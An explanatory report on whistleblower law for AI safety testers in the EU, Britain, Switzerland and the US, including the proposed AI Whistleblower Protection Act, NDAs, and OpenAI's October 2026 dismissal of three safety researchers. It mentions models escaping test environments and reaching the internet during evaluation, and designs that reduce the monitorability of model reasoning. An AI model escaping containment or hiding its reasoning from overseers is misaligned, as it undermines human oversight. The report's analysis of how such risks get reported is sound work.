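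Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Articles 91 to 93 let it demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through outside experts, and require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a tester reports that colleagues dropped alarming runs from a published score, the power to demand documents is probably the most useful, because the Commission can ask for the logs.

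The Digital Omnibus gave the Office stronger powers, including powers to enter company premises in the EU, question staff and order a company to preserve its data. These powers apply to AI systems, such as a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model. The Office may be unable to use them when a developer skips a biological-risk test, because that falls under the rules on the model itself.

### Promises in the Code of Practice

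Developers can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, to show how they comply with the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Measure 8.3 of the code's Safety and Security chapter commits signatories to a "healthy risk culture". Its examples include telling workers about the company's whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against workers who give the authorities information they reasonably believe to be true about systemic risks. The forms of retaliation it names include dismissal, demotion, legal action and poor evaluations.

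Unlike Article 87, this lets the worker report a risk without identifying a breach. But the code lists non-retaliation only as an example of a healthy culture, and a worker who loses their job cannot sue on a promise the company made to the Commission. The code may help that worker mainly as evidence of what the company said it would do.

Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral had signed the code by August 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

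### Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act

Britain left the EU before the Directive's deadline for national laws and still relies on the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which added whistleblower protection to the Employment Rights Act 1996. To be protected, a worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that it shows a listed type of wrongdoing. The list includes crimes, breaches of a legal obligation, environmental damage and, since April 2026, sexual harassment.

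The British Act also covers reports of danger to anyone's health or safety, whether or not anyone has broken a law. It therefore suits a tester whose employer has complied with every rule better than the Directive does. The danger must be "likely", which the Employment Appeal Tribunal interpreted in *Kraus v Penna* (2004) as more probable than not. A tester would therefore need grounds to believe that the model will probably endanger someone, but not that it will probably injure them.

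The conditions become stricter the further a report goes from the employer. Reasonable belief is enough for a report to the employer. A worker who goes to a "prescribed person", usually a regulator, must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and that the matter falls within that regulator's remit. *The Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) Order 2014* (2014) lists the prescribed persons. The list has more than 90 entries, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Regime* (2026).

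After its 2025 amendments, the list of prescribed persons had no body responsible for the safety of AI models. Ministers made another order amending the list on April 28, 2026 (UK Parliament, *Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2026*, 2026), so an employee should check the current version. The government's AI Security Institute is the obvious candidate to add. It tests frontier models before release but relies on developers' cooperation. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said only that the government might consider compulsory testing, according to ITPro's *Reports*.

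Some AI problems fall within an existing regulator's remit. The Information Commissioner's Office handles data protection, so it could receive a report that a model under test had broken into servers holding personal data. Ofcom, the communications regulator, is on the list for online safety. Members of Parliament are also on it, but only for matters that another person or body on the list covers.

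A worker can also report to someone not on the list, even a journalist. Section 43G of the 1996 Act protects such a disclosure if it is reasonable in the circumstances, the worker is not acting for personal gain, and a further condition is met, such as having already reported the matter to the employer. Section 43H relaxes some of these requirements for exceptionally serious failures. Under both sections, a tribunal decides afterwards whether the disclosure was reasonable, so relying on them is risky.

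The British Act is weakest on how employers must handle a report. Outside certain regulated sectors, they have no general duty to keep a whistleblowing policy, investigate a disclosure or give feedback (Legal 500, *What The Government’s Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform Could Mean For Employers*, 2026).

### The British reform proposals

Campaigners have tried to change the Act through private members' bills, which individual legislators introduce without government backing. Bills introduced in 2020, 2021 and December 2024 proposed an independent body for whistleblowers, according to Slaughter and May's *Whistleblowing Reform* (2026). None has become law. National Law Review's *UK Government Publishes Consultations on Whistleblowing and Employment Status* reports that the government is consulting on its own reforms until January 8, 2027, but has indicated that it sees no need for such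 a body.

One proposal in the UK government's consultation would require private employers with at least 50 employees to maintain a reporting procedure and follow up on disclosures. They would have to assess whether each report has merit, but would not have to investigate every one formally. Another proposal would remove the "substantially true" test for reports to regulators. The government also asks whether the list of wrongdoing adequately covers AI risks to public safety, national security and critical infrastructure, according to Withers' *The UK Government Consults On Potential Changes To Whistleblowing Law* (2026).

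A new category of wrongdoing would probably add little for AI testers, since the existing health and safety category is already broad. They would gain more from a prescribed person who understands model evaluations. The government prefers to help workers find the right regulator through an AI-assisted tool, but the tool won't help AI testers until such a regulator exists. Littler Mendelson expects the government to respond in 2027 (*UK Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform*, 2026).

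### London and Zurich staff of American developers

A London employee of an American developer can normally rely on Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996, even if their contract names California law. Section 204 makes the contract's governing law irrelevant, and the courts look mainly at where the employee works. Section 43B also covers breaches of foreign law, so the Act can protect an employee who tells their manager that the company has broken California's SB 53 or the EU AI Act.

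Sending the same report abroad is riskier. Neither the California attorney general nor the EU AI Office is a British prescribed person, so the tester would have to meet the stricter conditions of section 43G. AIWI notes that people outside the EU may use the AI Office's tool but do not gain the EU's protection against retaliation. American law is unlikely to protect the tester either, because American courts have generally declined to apply the whistleblower protections of Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank to employees working overseas.

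A Zurich employee has much less protection. Switzerland has no whistleblower statute for private companies, and in 2020 its parliament rejected the most recent attempt to create one. Swiss courts generally expect an employee to report to the employer first, then to the authorities, and to the public only as a last resort. If the employer dismisses someone for a justified report, the Code of Obligations treats the dismissal as abusive but still valid, and limits compensation to six months' pay. A report to the AI Office could be a crime, since Article 273 of the Swiss Criminal Code prohibits passing business secrets to foreign authorities.

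Koivula and Koch say that the Directive covers a person who works outside the EU under an EU employment contract, so a Zurich tester whose formal employer is an Irish subsidiary may have a claim that a colleague employed by a Swiss subsidiary lacks. Both should take Swiss legal advice before sending anything to Brussels, because protection from dismissal under an Irish contract might not prevent a Swiss prosecution.

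## What the proposed federal law would change

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (AWPA), a bill before Congress, would give AI workers in every American state the same basic protection. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsors the House version, H.R. 3460. The bill would probably do little for staff in London or Zurich, because nothing in its text extends it to work abroad.

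### What staff could report, and to whom

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect reports about two subjects. The first is an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse in security that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology "by theft or other means". For example, an engineer could report that a contractor's account can copy a new model's weights. A model's escape from its test environment usually wouldn't qualify, since nobody has acquired the technology.

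The second subject is an "AI violation", which has two parts:

- any violation of federal law related to, or committed during, the development, deployment or use of AI;
- any "failure to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI, whether the threat is to national security or to the public's health or safety.

The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group that supports the bill, considers it especially important that the bill covers dangers. To be protected, a tester would not have to predict 50 casualties, as in California, or connect the danger to a rule, as in the European Union.

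The bill applies the usual reasonable-belief test, which requires slightly more than sincerity, although Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes the requirement as acting in good faith.

The proposed law would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. This would include the freelancers whom California's SB 53 leaves out, as well as the engineer who finds a discarded test run while repairing a server, whom SB 53 might not cover.

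The bill would protect employees who report to a regulatory or law enforcement agency, the US attorney general, or any member or committee of Congress, even if they don't go to their employer first. It would also protect reports within the company to a supervisor or any colleague whom the employee reasonably believes has authority to investigate the problem or act on it. An employee who is mistaken about a colleague's authority would still be protected if the belief was reasonable and held in good faith. The bill would not protect reports to journalists.

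No contract could take these rights away. A worker who faced retaliation could file a complaint with the Department of Labor. If the department reached no final decision within 180 days, the worker could sue in federal court and have a jury trial. An employment contract could not require the worker to go through private arbitration first.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) found that the bill meets almost all of the institute's criteria for AI whistleblower legislation. The AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA) published a more critical assessment in July 2026, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026). It supports the bill but proposes amendments to the bill's scope, penalties, remedies and reporting channels. Its most important proposal concerns four words in the bill's definition of an AI violation.

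### "Failure to appropriately respond"

Suppose a tester finds on Monday that a new model substantially helps novices produce a dangerous virus. She tells her manager that afternoon, and he removes her from the team on Tuesday. On Wednesday the company's safety committee meets and begins work on a filter. Her report was accurate, and her manager is among the recipients listed in the bill.

The company could still argue that the bill never protected her. An AI violation requires a *failure* to respond, and on Monday afternoon the company had not yet had a chance to respond. She reasonably believed the danger was real, but she had no grounds to believe that anyone had mishandled it. A generous court might hold that information about a danger is also information "regarding" the company's handling of it, but she could not count on that when deciding whether to speak.

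The same words undermine her right to report outside the company. If she had written to a senator on Monday without telling her manager, the company could argue that it had not failed to respond to the danger because it did not know about it. In practice, the clause may require employees to report a danger internally first, much as New York's law does, but without New York's exceptions for emergencies and for supervisors who will not act.

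Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the words, so that the bill protects any report of a substantial and specific danger. They point out that the law protecting federal employees already uses this standard, which courts have applied for three decades, whereas no federal whistleblower law makes protection depend on a failure to respond "appropriately". They also object that a whistleblower would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the response, and that an employer could defeat a claim by pointing to any response, however cosmetic.

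Both objections are somewhat overstated, because the reasonable-belief test applies to the response as well as to the danger. Suppose the tester had waited until the filter was ready, got past it in half her attempts, and then reported that it did not work. She would not need to prove the filter inadequate, because her results would give her reasonable grounds to think so, and the company could not defeat her claim just by showing that a filter existed. She would still have to defend her beliefs about both the danger and the response, and the second depends on facts that the company controls. A tester who learns that "the committee is looking at it" may be unable to judge whether the committee is doing enough.

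The clause therefore favors people who report late. In the Hugging Face case, the OpenAI team that saw models reaching the internet in May 2026 would have struggled to identify a failed response at that point. An employee who objected after June 27, when on-call staff let the evaluation continue despite an alert, would have had a better claim. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed staff warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. Those employees might also have had a better claim. A law meant to expose dangers early should not give its strongest protection to staff whom managers have already ignored.

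Holding testers to the stricter standard of proof that Congress already applies to some federal employees would address the concern behind the clause better than withholding protection from every early warning. Testers are paid to find dangers, so without the clause almost every alarming test result would become a protected disclosure, and a company that later dismissed a tester for poor work could face a claim based on a routine report. The tester would still have to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The stricter standard covers federal employees whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing. When they rely on reports made in the normal course of their duties, they must also show that the agency acted in reprisal.

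### Breaches of state law

The only legal violations the AWPA covers are violations of federal law. Most legal duties concerning safety testing come from state law. An employee who reported that a developer had skipped a test promised in its safety framework, for example, would be reporting a violation of California's SB 53, not federal law. The bill would protect that employee only if skipping the test also amounted to a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, which is hard to show when the test was needed to identify the danger.

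Gitau and colleagues propose that the bill also protect reports of breaches of state AI laws, and that it add state regulators and attorneys general to the list of recipients. The bill may already cover these recipients, since its phrase "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" is not limited to federal agencies. Protecting reports about state laws would matter most outside California. An employee in San Francisco can already report a breach of SB 53 under section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, but a colleague testing the same model in another state may have no equivalent protection.

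The critique concedes that the amendment would complicate the law. The Department of Labor would have to interpret new state AI statutes that differ from one another, and a state legislature could expand a federal right by passing a bill. Limiting the amendment to AI laws reduces this problem but does not remove it. Politics is a harder obstacle, because some members of Congress who want federal AI legislation want it to replace the state laws that the amendment would reinforce.

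### Outside evaluators

The bill defines an employer as someone who pays a worker for work. A freelancer whom a developer pays to attack its model is the developer's contractor, so the developer could not punish them for a protected report. But a researcher at an outside evaluation group such as METR usually draws a salary from the group, which makes the group the employer, so the bill would not protect the researcher from retaliation by the developer.

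Suppose a researcher at an outside evaluation group sees a developer omit its most alarming test runs from a published result, reasonably believes that this breaks federal law, and tells a member of Congress. The group could not lawfully fire her for telling Congress, because the bill does not require that her employer committed the violation. But the developer could bar her from its systems or end its agreement with the group. If she instead reported the omission to the developer's safety team, the bill might not protect her, because it covers internal reports only when they are made to people who work for her employer.

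Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to anyone who receives access to a non-public AI system, or to related safety information, from a developer under a written agreement. They would also widen the definition of "employer" to include any organisation that can influence the person's work through a contract, whether or not it pays them. They cite the federal contractor statute, 41 U.S.C. 4712, and *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), in which the Supreme Court held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of a listed company's contractors.

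These precedents don't fully support the proposal. The workers in *Lawson* sued the private firms that employed them, and the contractor statute likewise gives remedies against the worker's own employer. Neither stops a client from ending a contract with a firm whose staff have spoken out, which is what evaluators have most reason to fear. The critique's stronger historical point is that narrow definitions have defeated whistleblower laws before. Grassley and Senator Patrick Leahy complained that the Department of Labor had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley cases, many because the whistleblower worked for a subsidiary, and Congress amended the law in 2010.

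The proposal is also broad enough to cover people whom the developer did not bring in to look for dangers. For example, the staff of a bank that tries an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement would qualify because they have access to a non-public system. American developers mostly grant outside access voluntarily, so some might respond to new legal risks by granting less. A narrower amendment could cover people and organisations that a developer engages to test or audit safety, and forbid the developer to cut off their access because of a protected report. The developer could still end an agreement for other reasons, such as careless work or a leak of confidential data.

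### Refusing an order, and going public

The AWPA would not protect an employee who quietly refuses to do something illegal, because the employee has not made a report. If a federal agency had asked for the logs of alarming runs and a manager told a tester to delete them, the tester would be safer explaining the refusal to a supervisor, which would count as reporting a suspected violation. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting the refusal itself when the employee reasonably believes that the order would break federal law or a state AI law. They would also protect employees who help someone else make a disclosure.

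The requirement of reasonable belief makes it harder for staff to use legal doubts as an excuse to refuse work they dislike, a concern employers might have. Federal employees already have both protections, and California and New York also protect refusals. The amendment would still not protect a tester who refuses to help release a model that is dangerous but lawful.

The critique's most contentious proposal is to protect public disclosure when internal or external reporting has failed or is futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. The European Union's directive has similar conditions, but a person who relies on the failure of earlier reports must have reported to an authority. The American proposal's summary refers to "internal or external" reporting. Taken literally, that wording would protect a tester who went to a journalist after a manager ignored one message.

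The need to protect public disclosure is also smaller in the United States, because the bill lets a worker approach any of the 535 voting members of Congress, who would be hard to dismiss as all unable to help. Publishing details of a biological capability could cause the harm the tester fears, and the details cannot be withdrawn once they are public. The case for the amendment is strongest when a release is imminent, because a congressional office may take weeks to understand a technical warning. If Congress protects public disclosure at all, it could limit the protection to imminent releases and to statements that the danger exists, excluding details that would help someone exploit it.

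### The employers' case

Grassley presents the bill as compatible with business interests. In the interview recorded in his office's *Grassley Discusses AI Whistleblower Protection Act During a Starting Point Interview*, he said that he supports free enterprise and regards the government as "legitimately a referee" within it. An employer could agree with him on this and still object to the bill.

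The AWPA's most serious problem is its breadth. Unlike SB 53, it has no threshold of computing power or revenue. Its definition of AI includes machine-learning techniques designed to approximate a cognitive task, and excludes only common products with AI built in, such as word processors. The bill covers any employer in commerce and any federal violation "related to" the use of AI. A hospital clerk who reported a billing offence committed using a machine-learning system could claim to be an AI whistleblower. Such people may well deserve protection, but a law written for AI safety is an odd way to provide it, and employers outside the AI industry would have good reason to oppose the bill. Congress could address this by limiting the clause on violations to laws on AI safety, security or testing.

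Employers could also object that the bill contains no rules for handling secrets. California exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests, whereas the AWPA lets a worker send sensitive information to any congressional office and does not regulate what happens to it afterward. The bill protects only a "lawful act" of disclosure, which would exclude some leaks, but this limit does little to help a company once its security weakness is circulating among congressional staff.

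Another objection is that the Department of Labor would have to decide whether an employee could reasonably think a company's response to, say, a biological risk was inappropriate. That comes close to reviewing the decision to release the model, and the department has no evident expertise in that. Employers and the bill's critics may share an interest in deleting "failure to appropriately respond", because many cases would then no longer involve the adequacy of the company's safeguards.

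Some opponents of binding rules would have the industry regulate itself instead. Lau and colleagues report that on September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord that commits the companies to internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Auditors could catch some failures without any employee taking a risk. But the accord cannot give a dismissed employee a claim in court, which only legislation or a contract can do.

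### Nineteen months without a vote

The bill went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, urging support for it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. By June 2026 the committee had still taken no recorded action on the bill, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

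In late September 2026, Grassley tried to bypass the committee by asking the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports the attempt without naming an objector, and lists the bill as still pending on November 5. According to Lau and colleagues, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, so the objection may have come from Grassley's own party.

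The failure is weak evidence of opinion in the Senate. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) describes senators of both parties blocking one another's requests in the last week before the election campaign, including one for a children's online safety bill. A senator may block a request because they object to the bill's content, to the lack of a hearing, or to giving a colleague a victory.

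Congress often attaches stalled bills to the annual defence bill, which it passes almost every year. MeriTalk reported that the House Armed Services Committee approved its version by 44 votes to 12 on June 4, 2026. In late November negotiators were still working on a final text, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Whistleblower protections would have to compete for a place in that text with other provisions, such as new limits on chip exports to China, which House leaders of both parties have endorsed.

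### Whether federal law will replace state law

Obernolte, the AWPA's sponsor in the House, is also a leading advocate of overriding state AI laws. In June 2026 he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the draft would override state laws on how developers build AI models, and that the override would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. States could still regulate how people use AI, and their general privacy, consumer protection and civil rights laws would survive. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

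The sponsors divided the draft into separate bills. The one on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July. It would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent organisations.

An override would affect whistleblowers even if it never mentioned them. State employment laws of general application, such as section 1102.5, would probably survive because they do not regulate how anyone builds a model. SB 53 is an AI safety law, so a developer could argue that the override had removed its protection for reports of catastrophic risk. The override could also remove the state duties that staff now report developers for breaching. New federal duties would replace some of these, and breaching a federal duty would count as an AI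 violation under the AWPA, so the proposed amendment on state law would matter much less. The table shows the likely position of a safety tester in California.

| What Congress passes | Report that the developer broke its safety framework | Report of a danger that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|
| Neither bill | Protected by section 1102.5 | Protected by SB 53 if the danger meets the catastrophic-risk threshold |
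| AWPA only | Protected by section 1102.5; the AWPA adds protection only if the developer also failed to respond to a danger | SB 53 as now, and the AWPA if the developer failed to respond appropriately |
| FRONTIER Act with the override | Protected by section 1102.5 if the breach also violates the new federal law | Doubtful, because the override might remove SB 53's protection |
| Both | Protected by both the AWPA and section 1102.5 if the breach also violates the new federal law | Protected by the AWPA if the developer failed to respond appropriately; SB 53 doubtful |

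A tester in California would be worst off if Congress passed the override alone. The table's condition about federal violations matters because, under a law that required a developer to write a risk plan but not to follow it, staff would have no federal violation to report when the company ignored its plan.

The override may be losing support. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws that are less strict, and may proceed without Obernolte. Under that version, SB 53's whistleblower protection would have a good chance of surviving.

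### The new Congress in January 2027

The AWPA, the FRONTIER Act and the legislative override of state law will all lapse unless they become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Obernolte said in September that the pieces of his package could be ready for a House vote in December, but Congress also faces a December 11 deadline to avoid a government shutdown, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*.

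If the AWPA lapses, its supporters will have to reintroduce it and start again in committee. That would be the easiest time to remove the words about an appropriate response, because they could change the text without a formal amendment. Democrats will control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and will choose the committee chairs who decide which bills get a hearing. They will still need some Republican votes in the Senate, where ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes. They will also need either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto.

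Trump's executive order of December 2025 will not lapse when the bills do. It directs federal agencies to identify and challenge state AI laws they consider "onerous" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so the administration can keep contesting those laws in court while Congress starts again.

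## Confidentiality agreements and the line between reporting and leaking

Whatever Congress passes, a tester considering reporting a failure will probably read their employment contract before any statute. The contract will forbid sharing confidential information, and it may not explain which reports the law permits anyway. Developers need such contracts because rivals and foreign governments want their secrets, but a clause meant to prevent theft can also keep a tester from reporting a failure. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information, which they deny.

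### Why staff stay silent

An NDA discourages reports mainly because it covers so much. Anthropic's agreement for independent contractors, for example, lets a contractor disclose confidential information when the work reasonably requires it or when a law or court order requires it. Whistleblower laws usually permit reports but do not require them, so a contractor who told a regulator about a skipped test could not rely on the exception for legally required disclosures. The contractor would have to know that a statute protected them and trust that it overrode the agreement.

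A non-disparagement agreement goes further, because it also covers opinions and facts that are already public. Employees usually sign one in return for severance pay or equity when they leave, at which point they no longer have a job to lose by speaking out. Some agreements also forbid any mention of the agreement itself, so outsiders can't tell whether a former employee has no complaints or has agreed not to voice them. OpenAI's terms became notorious when Kokotajlo refused them, but Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its departing staff had also signed non-disparagement agreements. It said it would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns.

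A company that controls share sales can discourage criticism even if no contract clause forbids it. Staff at a private company cannot sell their shares on a stock exchange, so they wait for the company to organise a sale to investors. The company decides who may take part and how much each person may sell. An engineer with $2 million in shares may have no other way to sell them, and may hesitate to criticise the company. In 2024, after press reports about OpenAI's power to exclude people from these sales, the company said that former employees could sell on the same terms as current staff.

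Many restrictions of this kind would fail in court. SB 53, for example, bans contracts that block the reports it protects. But a void clause can still deter an employee who doesn't know it is void or can't afford to find out. If the engineer sees a one-in-ten chance of losing the shares, the expected loss is $200,000, with no personal gain from reporting to offset it. If the engineer stays silent, the company never has to sue, so no judge can strike out the clause.

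The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described this uncertainty in *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026). Workers who want to report wrongdoing risk reprisals and may also worry about what their employment and confidentiality agreements allow. GAO found that private employers' practices may encourage reports if they build trust, while fear of retaliation may discourage them. The Anti-Fraud Coalition, an advocacy group that already favored dismantling "gag" agreements, treats the findings as support for that position in *GAO Report Highlights Federal Protections for Whistleblowers*.

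Clearer wording would help, but even government agencies leave out wording that the law requires. Federal law requires NDAs for federal employees to state that they do not override whistleblower rights. GAO checked 22 Internal Revenue Service agreements from August 2018 to April 2024 and found that 17 omitted the statement and five included only part of it, according to The Trusted Professional's *GAO: IRS Needs to Improve Compliance With Anti-Gag Provision Requirements*. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Use of Anti-gag Clauses* found that the commission's agreements with its employees broke the same law. An agency may omit the statement through carelessness, but an employee who signs the agreement has no way of knowing that.

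### Agreements that break the law by themselves

Rule 21F-17 of the SEC, the financial regulator, forbids any action that impedes a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC treats imposing a restrictive agreement as a violation in itself, so it can act before a company enforces the agreement and without finding a whistleblower whom the agreement silenced.

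The SEC brought the first case in 2015, against the engineering contractor KBR. KBR had required witnesses in its internal investigations to sign a statement warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the interview without the legal department's approval. The SEC did not know of anyone the statement had stopped from coming forward, or of any attempt to enforce it, but KBR still paid $130,000 and changed the wording. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake when interviewing its testers about a discarded run.

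In 2024 J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million over agreements that let clients answer the SEC's questions but not contact the SEC voluntarily. An exception for disclosures "required by law" has a similar gap, because it doesn't cover voluntary reports. The SEC's rule against impeding whistleblowers also applies to private companies. Monolith Resources, a privately held energy technology firm, paid $225,000 in 2023 because its separation agreements required departing staff to give up any whistleblower award.

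Rule 21F-17 protects only reports to the SEC. A developer could comply by adding an exception for the SEC to its confidentiality agreements and still leave staff unsure whether they may write to the California attorney general.

### Immunity for trade secrets

A tester may also fear a lawsuit over the documents attached to a report. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (18 U.S.C. 1833(b)) protects people from liability under federal and state trade-secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also covers secrets in court papers filed under seal. A tester who suspects that a published score leaves out the alarming runs could therefore take the logs to a lawyer and ask what to send to the attorney general.

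The immunity requires a suspected violation of law, so it does not cover a warning about a danger that breaks no law. It also does not excuse someone who breaks into a system to get the documents. It blocks claims under trade-secret law, but a company might still sue for breach of contract or dismiss the employee. The immunity may not end a lawsuit quickly. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), a federal court in Massachusetts let a company's claim proceed against an employee who had given documents to his lawyer, because the court could not yet tell whether he met the conditions for immunity.

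Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements or refer to a policy that does. The penalty for omitting it is mild. The employer cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from that employee under the Act.

### Why developers must be able to punish leaks

A frontier developer's most valuable secrets are easy to carry away, and the developer can't take them back once they leak. A model's weights are computer files, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A design idea may fit into one sentence and save a rival months of work.

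People do try to steal AI developers' secrets. In January 2026 a jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding of stealing the company's AI trade secrets while secretly working with Chinese firms. Authorities arrested a Saudi national in 2026 for allegedly bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

Secrecy can also serve safety. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that could accelerate other developers. People who want AI development to slow down have reason to support such redactions. Even very small disclosures can matter. METR (2026) warns its own staff in its confidentiality rules about the names they give calendar events, and about confirming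 that they lack access to something, since a denial also conveys information.

An employer can't let each employee decide which outsiders to trust. Researchers may misjudge what would help a rival even when they are honest, and others can falsely describe any contact as safety work. If a developer had to wait for proof of harm before dismissing anyone, it would usually act too late. A developer that can't rely on its staff to follow the rules will also show outside evaluators less.

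This argument is strongest for weights and designs, and weak for the mere fact that somebody skipped a test, which would hardly help a rival build anything. The hard cases concern designs that themselves affect safety. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report, cites a person familiar with talks between developers and evaluators, who said that crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. On September 9, 2026, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published questions to OpenAI about its new model, Astra, including how the company had assessed the effect on oversight of technical changes such as "opaque recurrence". OpenAI could hardly answer that question in full without revealing something about the design.

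### The dismissals of October 2026

Astra's design was also the subject of the leak inquiry that preceded the dismissal of Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three worked on safety or alignment, the effort to make models act as people intend. They had campaigned to preserve *monitorability*, people's ability to check a model's reasoning for signs of misbehavior. Many current models allow this because they write out their reasoning before they answer. In the summer of 2026, staff at AI companies were discussing designs that would write out less of it.

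The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report published in Hindustan Times, *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal asking companies not to adopt such designs. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar one. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and shared a version without company secrets with Greenblatt after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside review of the Hugging Face breach, which Greenblatt worked on as a contractor for METR. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's internal Slack and through Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

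On September 1 the technology news site The Information reported that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see their messages. Some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. A week after those meetings, on October 1, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

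OpenAI confirmed that it had parted with three people for violating its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI dismisses 3 researchers over alleged data mishandling*. The company did not identify the information. The Journal reported that the alleged misconduct included passing material to an outside safety organisation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

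The researchers replied on October 8 with an open letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They denied being the source of the article and said they had acted "within the working norms of the time", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They also said they had made their outside contacts in discussion with board members and senior executives. They urged OpenAI to bring in the outside assessors it had promised, preserve monitorability and let its researchers keep talking to other safety groups. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) also reports the letter's claim that Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

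Each also gave an individual account:

- Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings about monitorability.
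- Balesni wrote that OpenAI said he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies it and calls the reason a pretext, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).
- Wang said that OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had once needed the access for work and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake, reported it at once and shared it with nobody.

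OpenAI responded on October 9 in a statement printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. It said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and that the firings had nothing to do with raising concerns. It also said that it forgives good-faith mistakes, and agreed that the industry should preserve monitorability. OpenAI told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, that the three had broken policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

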